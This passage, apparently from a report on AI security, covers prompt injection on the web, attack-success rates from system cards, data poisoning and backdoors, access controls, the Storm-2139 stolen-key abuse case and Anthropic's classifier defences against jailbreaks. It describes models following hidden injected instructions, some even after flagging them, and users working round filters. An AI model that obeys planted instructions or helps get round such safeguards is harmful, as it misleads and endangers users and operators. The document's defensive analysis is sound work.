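Many of these injections seem to come from people who are hardly attackers, such as a site owner who wants to keep crawlers away from his photographs. The promotional group, about a tenth of the collection, is the closest match to the supplement seller. Almost nine in ten injections were invisible to human visitors. Some were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and others were in tiny or colourless text. The injections also tend to last. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier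 already contained an injection then.

Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages to deter AI agents. A few injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were crude and looked like experiments. The number that Google classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the count, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

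Both surveys probably undercount injections, since a search for known phrases misses reworded instructions. Khodayari and colleagues add that a site could show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The average over the whole web is also a poor guide to the risk on a particular subject, because an attacker needs only one page that the search engine ranks well for the relevant questions.

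### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different real injections by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text, 1.1 percent with the page's HTML code, 1.1 percent with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2 percent with the server's complete response.

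This is probably because the code shows that a passage is hidden, which makes it look suspicious. Converting a page to plain text, a common way to prepare it for a model, removes this clue. The difference is partly exaggerated because many pages in the two longest formats did not fit into the models' input. About 20 percent of the HTML runs and 26 percent of the complete-response runs failed with an error. Without the failed runs, the rates would be about 1.4 and 0.3 percent, still well below the rate for plain text.

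Small models were the most susceptible, following 8 percent of the injections in plain text. Commercial models with private parameters followed 5 in 800 across all formats, or 0.6 percent. In six runs, a model pointed out the hostile instruction but still followed it.

This experiment used ordinary injections from the web that nobody had adapted to the models. Developers use stronger attacks in their own tests and publish the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table shows some of the 2026 results for indirect injection.

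| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
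| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test environments, average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting. According to figures reported by VentureBeat, it resisted every attack in one environment and failed most of the scenarios in another. Repeated attempts also helped attackers. On the graphical interface, their success rate rose from 17.8 percent with one attempt to 78.6 percent with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have withstood every attempt.

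Anthropic's results for Opus 5, which The Decoder reported, are much better, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Even in a random sample of that size, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

OpenAI's models resist direct injection much better than indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99 percent against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

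These percentages do not measure a patient's chance of receiving a manipulated answer, which is lower because most conversations never involve an injection. But 2.87 percent is an average over many attacks, and a single well-made page could succeed far more often. The OpenAI and Anthropic rates also cannot be used to rank the two companies' models, because they come from different attacks, environments and numbers of attempts.

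### Ranking and marking the text

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from web pages, files and tools has no authority of its own. The training includes examples in which these sources conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one.

The ranking is harder to apply to a retrieved page than to a user's message, which may be why indirect attacks succeed more often. The model has to use the page to answer the question, and sometimes it should follow instructions on it, as when a patient uploads a leaflet and asks the chatbot to plan the week according to it. The model therefore has to decide which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write one that seems to belong.

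Software can also mark untrusted text before the model reads it, for example by enclosing a web page in special tags. Microsoft calls its version *spotlighting*, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking helps the model identify where a sentence came from, but the model still has to act on that information correctly.

Both methods make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out. David C says they add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that doesn't have one. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. This is weak evidence for such filters, because the survey collected injections by searching for known phrases and so could hardly contain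 the ones that such a filter would miss.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt to it. Anthropic therefore tests its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques.

### Limiting what the model can do

David C's main advice is to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what the system can do afterwards. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between two software developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. An unknown sender has no right to send messages from the clinic's account, so an assistant that has just read the sender's e-mail shouldn't be able to either.

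Ordinary software can enforce this rule, so it holds even if the injection controls the model completely. The rule prevents a whole class of harm, including e-mails that spread from one assistant to the next. It also makes the assistant less convenient, because the assistant needs a person's approval to answer routine enquiries from strangers.

Some safeguards leave the decision to the user. OpenAI's Safe Url feature, as described by Blockchain News, detects when a prompt injection would send data from a conversation to a third party. It shows the user the data that would be sent and either waits for confirmation or blocks the transfer. This protects people who read the warning, but only makes a leak less likely for those who click through warnings out of habit. It also depends on the software detecting the transfer.

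David C also recommends logging what the model does, including failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an injection, so the failures may give the operator some warning. The logs are less useful against an attacker who can practise on a similar system elsewhere.

Limits on a chatbot's actions do little against a false answer. The clinic's chatbot may have no tools beyond search, and the harm occurs when the patient believes what it writes. The clinic could still restrict parts of the output. If its software displayed only phone numbers and links from an approved list, no injection could send a patient to a fake support line through the chatbot. Software can't check medical advice against such a list. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot praise a supplement and leave out its interaction with insulin, neither the approved list nor the limits on actions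 would block the answer.

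## Access controls on data and on models

Access controls on data restrict people who plant text, such as the supplement seller, while controls on models restrict hostile users, who may want scam e-mails or malware. The clinic's staff can restrict access to its document store, but dataset publishers, Wikipedia's volunteers and the company that sells access to the model set most of the other controls.

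### Fingerprints for training data

A publisher whose dataset is a list of web addresses can include a cryptographic hash of each page beside its address. Suppose that in March the publisher's software downloads the diabetes charity's page and computes a hash beginning 9c41. In May the seller buys the lapsed domain and puts up his own page. When a developer downloads the dataset in June, her software computes a hash beginning e07b for the page it receives. The hashes don't match, so the software discards the page without anyone having to read it. Making the new page resemble the old one doesn't help the seller, because with a strong function such as SHA-256, changing one letter gives a completely different hash.

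A hash check protects only the developers who run it. Carlini and colleagues found that two older sets of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes but had no official download program. Of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each, only one could verify the hashes. The publishers of LAION-5B had released hashes of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself, so a swapped image would have gone unnoticed. The researchers added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

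Hash checks also reject pages that have changed for good reasons. Conceptual Captions, an image dataset from 2018, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62 percent of those still online, although the researchers found only one suspicious domain when they searched the dataset. Website owners had mostly made ordinary changes, such as resizing a picture. A charity's web page would also fail the check if the charity corrected a dosage on it.

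A perceptual hash is a more tolerant fingerprint that stays the same when an image changes slightly. It would keep many of the harmless images, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches. Tolerating small changes would be even riskier for text, where an attack may consist only of replacing "unsafe" with "safe".

Within a company, hashes can reveal tampering with stored data. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes an attack that lowers the accuracy of image classifiers through changes too small to see. The paper recommends keeping a reference copy of the dataset and comparing strong hashes, since an attacker may be able to forge a match with an older function such as MD5. This also works for text files, provided that whoever can alter the training data can't also alter the reference copy.

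Carlini and colleagues' proposed scheme also assumes that the publisher is honest. If an employee of the publisher adds the seller's false page to the list, the hash check will reject any later correction to that page.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Hashes are of little use against a false edit timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot, because articles are meant to change. Carlini and colleagues recommend that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day. Only trusted moderators should be able to change the held copy, because an attacker might otherwise use the delay to delete true passages.

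Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a false edit made at a random moment would be live when its article was copied about 10 percent of the time (2.5/24). Comparing this with the 6.5 percent of articles that the researchers thought an attacker could corrupt under the existing system doesn't show how much randomising would help, because the 6.5 percent was a deliberately low estimate and the 10 percent is a rough average.

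Both calculations rely on past edit records rather than a trial. The defences would be weaker for neglected articles and those in small languages, where editors are slower. They would also be weaker against someone who uses several accounts to restore a deleted falsehood, and would miss an edit subtle enough to look valid to a human reviewer.

Common Crawl, which supplies most web text for training, has no trusted original copy and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an item only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one page, but it would do less against the operators of the fake support lines, who publish thousands of posts a day.

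### Document stores, approved sources and moderators

Restricting who can add texts to a company's document store stops retrieval poisoning of the kind in *PoisonedRAG*, because the attacker has to add texts to the store. A clinic, for example, could let its chatbot read the whole store but allow only two pharmacists to add documents, and require each to approve the other's additions. The attack's success rate in the *PoisonedRAG* experiment indicates how important these permissions are, but not how often they fail in practice.

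The most likely gap is software that automatically imports suppliers' leaflets or incoming e-mails, because the supplement seller could then add a document by sending it. Imported material could go into a separate store until a pharmacist has checked it.

The clinic could limit web searches to a list of approved sources, such as national health authorities and a few medical journals. This would shut out the seller's website and his comments on Reddit, and the test of blocking public platforms suggests that the loss in measured quality might be small. It would not stop someone who gets text onto an approved site, as the Dark Sourcery scammers did with government and university pages. The list also needs regular review, because if it included the diabetes charity's web address, that address would stay approved after the seller bought it.

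A list of approved sources may contain nothing about an obscure compound. The clinic would then have to make sure that the chatbot reports that it found no source instead of answering from its training data, which the list does not filter.

Moderators on public platforms can remove planted comments, which protects every model that would have read them. But they have to act before a crawler or search engine copies the page. The fake phone numbers remained in archived copies after they were deleted. The research on deep-research agents gives no figures for how often Reddit's moderators act in time.

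### Signed provenance

A digital signature avoids the main drawback of hashes because it lets a page change. The charity would sign each new version of its page with a secret key, and a developer's software would check the signature against a public key obtained earlier. The seller could buy the domain but not the secret key, so his page would fail the check, while the charity's corrected dosage would pass.

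A signature only identifies the signer. The seller can sign his own page, so developers still have to decide whom to trust. They also can't treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud while most honest pages are unsigned. Signatures would be most useful for a short list of approved sources whose owners agree to sign what they publish.

### Accounts, keys and usage limits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can require users to have an account. Software such as the clinic's website usually identifies itself with an *API key*, a secret string that it sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the model in the clinic's name and at its expense.

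Accounts let a company link harmful requests from the same customer. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes how this works on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and looks for customers whose requests are often or seriously harmful. An employee may review the flagged material. Microsoft then e-mails the customer and can suspend the account if the abuse continues. Customers who handle sensitive data can apply to have this monitoring turned off.

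Suspending an account does little if the user can open another. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Microsoft credits its seizure of the group's infrastructure and better detection with cutting fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent, so about 40 percent continued. Most of these accounts had nothing to do with language models, but the figure is one of the few measurements of any account control.

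Usage limits cap how many requests an account can make or how much money it can spend. They slow down a user who tries hundreds of versions of a jailbreak, and they limit the bill if someone steals an account's API key. They can't prevent harm that takes only one answer, and an attacker with many accounts can get around them by spreading requests among the accounts.

### Identity checks and tiers of access

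Developers now ask some users to prove who they are. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, in a version from October 2026, requires a physical government-issued identity document and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes a new verified identity harder to obtain than a new e-mail address. OpenAI may also check a business against registration or tax records. Those who fail verification keep their existing access, so the check restricts access only to certain products and models.

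The strictest checks apply to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders may make the same request. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. The restricted version, a new release of Mythos, lacked some of these safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

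In October, Anthropic divided its vetted access into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, qualifying security professionals get advanced capabilities and fewer classifiers blocking their requests. The programme is open only to paid plans and accounts with billing set up, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with two levels. In the summer of 2026, Daybreak Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gave access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Red required separate approval, and an administrator had to switch on the model for each project, which kept it away from the rest of the organisation. OpenAI says approved users may still meet refusals and other safeguards.

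Individual members also have to protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at sign-in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, but its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives 1 October for existing users. But the device doesn't protect an API key that someone has copied, and approved projects can still use API keys.

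OpenAI gives no figures in its help pages for how much misuse these checks prevent. The drawbacks for honest users are clearer. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals for Daybreak verification, and its support staff can't override or explain a result. The company also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process, for which it apologised. They could reapply, but with no guarantee of regaining access.

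Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that an outside company, Persona, holds users' documents and selfies, and that contracts limit what its partners may do with the data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worry their data will be used in other ways. A security researcher without an accepted document may be unable to get access. More broadly, two AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out.

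The drawbacks of restricting access may be acceptable for a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. But restricting access would give very little protection against false medical claims, because any ordinary model can write them.

### Fine-tuning jobs

Customers with fine-tuning access can alter a model as well as use it. The company that sells this access can screen the uploaded examples before training and test the model afterwards. Screening should stop crude uploads, such as a file of harmful instructions, but probably not the subtler datasets in Qi and colleagues or *Phantom Transfer*.

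Testing the finished model is a more promising way to detect lost refusals, because the company can send the same harmful requests before and after training, but such a test could miss a backdoor. The company could also restrict fine-tuning to verified customers, who would have more to lose if a harmful model were traced to them. But verification wouldn't stop a clinic from uploading a poisoned public dataset in good faith, since the clinic would pass any identity check.

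### The Storm-2139 case

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used stolen API keys to make harmful images through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (date from Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The details that follow are Microsoft's allegations, not findings by a court.

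The service had most of the controls described above. Customers had to meet eligibility criteria, provide accurate contact details and accept rules against sexual and hateful content. Software filtered their requests and monitored their accounts. The eligibility checks could not stop the network once it had a key, because the key belonged to a customer who had already passed them.

Microsoft stated in the complaint that it did not know exactly how the network had obtained all of the keys. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the company's January 2025 announcement, that the group used credentials scraped from public websites. Programmers often forget to remove keys from code before publishing it, and thieves run software that searches for them. Microsoft had advised customers to check for exposed keys, to replace their keys regularly,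 and to use a sign-in system instead of keys for serious work. But keys remained the default for most Azure services.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote tools for using the stolen keys; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels; and users, who generated images with them. People with no programming skill could use the tools, which also showed when a filter had rejected a request and so helped users work out how to get past it. The output included thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Three of the users whom Microsoft traced apparently made nothing that broke its rules, so some people may only have wanted cheap access.

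According to Microsoft's May 2025 account, the company noticed the abuse in late July 2024 and revoked the first key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft then declared a company-wide security incident, replaced the affected customers' keys, helped those customers improve their security and strengthened its filters. Microsoft says the network would have kept using the keys beyond September 2024 if the company had not replaced them.

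So replacing the keys apparently ended their known use about three months before the lawsuit. The suit instead allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on, under a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Members then began to blame one another, some in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers, and this helped investigators identify defendants. Members also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft prepared criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad.

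Microsoft takes the members' reaction as proof of a powerful deterrent. The infighting is evidence of disruption, but counts of harmful images or stolen keys before and after the seizure would be much better evidence, and Microsoft has published neither. The sender of one e-mail, dated 11 January 2025, claimed that a member was still selling access to Azure, and according to the complaint, some of the network's activity also took place that month. Microsoft's list of disruptions runs to June 2026, and its entry on the case includes the seizure but no final judgment or conviction.

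### From images to text

The model in the Storm-2139 case was DALL·E, an image generator, but the same Azure service also sells OpenAI's text models. These use the same kinds of key, so a thief could just as easily have produced scam e-mails or hateful posts through a legitimate company's account. Monitoring might then have led Microsoft to warn or suspend the company whose key was stolen.

A thief with the clinic's API key might be able to alter its chatbot as well as run up its bill. According to Microsoft, the part of the service that accepts API keys includes functions for uploading files and fine-tuning models, although Microsoft doesn't accuse Storm-2139 of altering chatbots this way. The clinic can reduce the risk by restricting its website's credentials to asking the model questions.

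Text would be harder to trace than images, because a paragraph copied into an e-mail carries no record of its origin. Microsoft attaches such a record, called Content Credentials, to the images that its AI services make. The network's tools could remove this record, but enough of it survived to help investigators establish where many of the images came from.

Stolen credentials remain a problem in 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how attackers harvested credentials from exposed AI gateways, which are programs an organisation uses to send requests to several models. Gateways attract attackers because a single one may hold the keys to every model the organisation uses.

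### Insiders and open models

An insider can misuse legitimate access. A pharmacist whom the supplement seller pays can add a false document with her own password, and the system will accept it because she is authorised to add documents. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, and recording who added each document makes it easier to investigate. Organisations can also grant access only temporarily. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, can see customers' flagged prompts only on secured computers and after a manager approves the request. All of these measures slow down honest staff, which is probably why small organisations tend to skip them.

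Account controls don't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Users can run these models on their own computers, where no company can see their requests, limit them or close an account. They can also train away the refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. Restrictions on commercial models are therefore most useful against abuse that requires abilities open models lack. For spam, insults and false product reviews, a determined user can switch to an open model.

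Controls on data don't depend on who runs the model. A clinic that downloads an open model can still verify the hashes of its training files, lock its document store and restrict its searches to approved sources.

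## Content filters on training data, inputs and outputs

A content filter might catch a false leaflet that an authorised pharmacist has added, because the filter examines the text and not the person who supplied it. The clinic and the companies behind its chatbot can filter text at five points:

| Point | What the filter examines | Common tools | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Billions of web pages, before training | Rules, quality scores, small classifiers | The model never learns from a good page |
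| Fine-tuning set | Thousands of examples, before training | Outlier detectors, language models as judges | The developer loses a good example |
| Retrieved passage | A few passages for each question | Perplexity, comparison with other passages | The answer lacks a good source |
| User's prompt | Every request | Classifiers | An honest user gets a refusal |
| Model's answer | Every answer, often while the model is writing it | Classifiers, checks against a database | A harmless answer breaks off |

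Rules need the least computation, and might discard pages that are very short or contain words from a blocklist. A small model can score a page's quality by how closely it resembles text that the developer considers good. A classifier trained on labelled examples scores each text for harm, and software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A language model can also judge texts by following written instructions instead of learning from labelled examples, but running one over billions of pages takes a lot of computation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that pretraining datasets are so large that developers have to rely on imperfect methods that need little computation, such as keyword lists and small classifiers.

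A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. A filter's *recall* is the share of harmful items it catches. Its *precision* is the share of blocked items that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful items are as well as on how good the filter is.

### Wrong text in good form

Quality scores and most rules measure the form of a text, so a false page can pass if it is well formed. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to crawlers. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of its code samples. A public pipeline for cleaning code still kept 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub.

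They also tested *crawler tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Curation kept 16.4 percent of the tarpit text at first, and 91.9 percent after a trivial change in punctuation. Common Crawl already holds 564 documents from three sites running these kinds of tools, and one tarpit page is in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. That is a tiny amount of text, but the people behind it had made little effort to hide it. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted under long articles had a further advantage because the article's well-formed text counted in their favour.

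### Why rare poison makes precision low

Even a filter that recognises most poison has trouble when poison is rare. As an illustration, with invented error rates, suppose that a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them contain poison. A filter catches 95 percent of the poisoned documents and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

- Poisoned documents removed: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238
- Poisoned documents remaining: 250 − 238 = 12
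- Clean documents removed: 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million
- Precision: 238 ÷ (238 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.0024 percent

Only about one in 42,000 of the removed documents was poisoned, so a reviewer who checked one a minute would need about 700 hours, on average, to find each poisoned one. The corpus has four million clean documents for every poisoned one, so the filter removes far more clean documents than poisoned ones, even though it removes a large share of the poisoned documents and only a small share of the clean ones. For half of the removed documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in four million.

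The filter could still be worth using, because the 12 remaining documents are far fewer than the 100 with which Souly and colleagues failed to plant a backdoor. An attacker could respond by planting 5,000 documents so that 250 remained, but at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, this would mean trying 3.8 million pages, more than they consider feasible.

That reasoning depends on the filter's mistakes being random, which is unlikely. If one fluent document gets past the filter, others in the same style probably will too, and all 250 could remain. The clean documents it removes would probably also be similar to each other. A filter for false claims about supplements might remove much of the honest discussion of supplements, which would be a bigger loss to the clinic than a random 1 percent of all documents.

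Developers can lose fewer clean documents by sending flagged documents to a second filter instead of deleting them. If the second filter in the example had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the developer would lose 100,000 clean documents instead of 10 million, and about 24 poisoned ones would remain.

Poison can make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set, but this doesn't help a filter that can't recognise it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset of mathematics problems, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found no poison. The filters tested on the Phantom Transfer datasets failed in the same way.

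A filter can also remove clean data when nobody has attacked. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested its poison filter on clean sets of captioned images, and the filter removed 5 to 10 percent of each single-source set and 20 percent of a mixed set. A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset contains poison has to accept such losses every time.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

It is easier to filter out a topic than a disguised attack. Scientific papers about dangerous viruses use distinctive terms, which their writers have no reason to hide. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed such material from pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They aimed to produce open models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, even after a user had trained away the models' refusals.

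The filter had two stages. Software first looked for 6,178 technical terms and passed any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This cut 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 34 million out of 410 million. Most were probably harmless. In a test, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, and 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That second figure is probably too high for web data, because more than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the web. To create training data for the classifier, the researchers had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents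 that the blocklist had flagged. By their counts, it labelled only about 11 percent as relevant. If that sample is typical, the strict filter discarded around eight harmless documents for every relevant one.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. One test was multiple choice. In the other, the researchers presented each answer to the model separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

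| Filtering | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist alone at first, both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models scored at or near the level of guessing on the second test and lost little or no general ability. The higher general average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the final word of a passage, so it may not reflect a real improvement. The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50 percent on the standard version of the multiple-choice test, so it is unclear how well the method works on a much stronger model.

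The effect was hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a great deal, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good enough data.

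But the filtered models regained the ability when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the abstract. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore supply much of what the filter had removed. *Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the supplied text in this way, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model, although an expert paper is less useful to a beginner than an explanation of it.

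Filtering training data seems to work against harmful knowledge but not against harmful behaviour. In other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be insulting. If they are right, filtering would do little about hate speech or scam e-mails. It could still limit the damage from a backdoor that switches off refusals, because the model would not have learned the filtered facts.

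O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false biology in their own training data to confuse the models. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well, and that they wrote the documents too independently of one another to teach a consistent false belief.

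### More precise ways to remove knowledge

When a filter removes a whole document because part of it is dangerous, much of the discarded text is useful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

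The effect also grew with model size. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses a worry that a model must understand a subject to recognise what to refuse.

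Filters also miss some documents, which makes them less effective. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and found that filtering quickly became less effective when some of the Spanish was unlabelled. In their alternative, the labelled documents update only a reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled documents on the same subject tend to update that part too, so deleting it also removes much of what the model learned from them.

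In a more realistic test, on biology in Wikipedia, this method balanced knowledge removed and knowledge kept better than filtering did, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. It was no harder to reverse than strict filtering, since the model relearned the biology from 92 million tokens in both cases. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made relearning harder by also training the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. Restoring medical knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

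All of these models are small, and a larger one may learn more from the few documents a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with what to do about fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Commercial developers could help answer both, but the documents they publish with their models often omit how much data they filtered.

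### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in it and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's best-documented system of this kind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

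*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It might allow questions about common medicines and block questions about obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes prompts and answers for every category on the list. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything technical, then fine-tune language models on all of this data.

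The first system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. At every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The user could therefore start reading before the model had finished.

Anthropic tested two versions in different ways. For the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, although a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer led to one apparent success. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

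Anthropic tested the improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent worked on the unguarded model and 4.4 percent on the guarded one. The classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

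Human attackers did better in a public test in February 2025, when 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attacks for five days, but in the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. Even so, the system failed after about 3,700 hours of attacks, although an earlier version had resisted 3,000 hours.

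Some attackers had asked the model to disguise its answers, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answers looked innocent on their own. For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an *exchange classifier*, which examines the answer together with the prompt. This made the system more robust but required more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive check in front of it.

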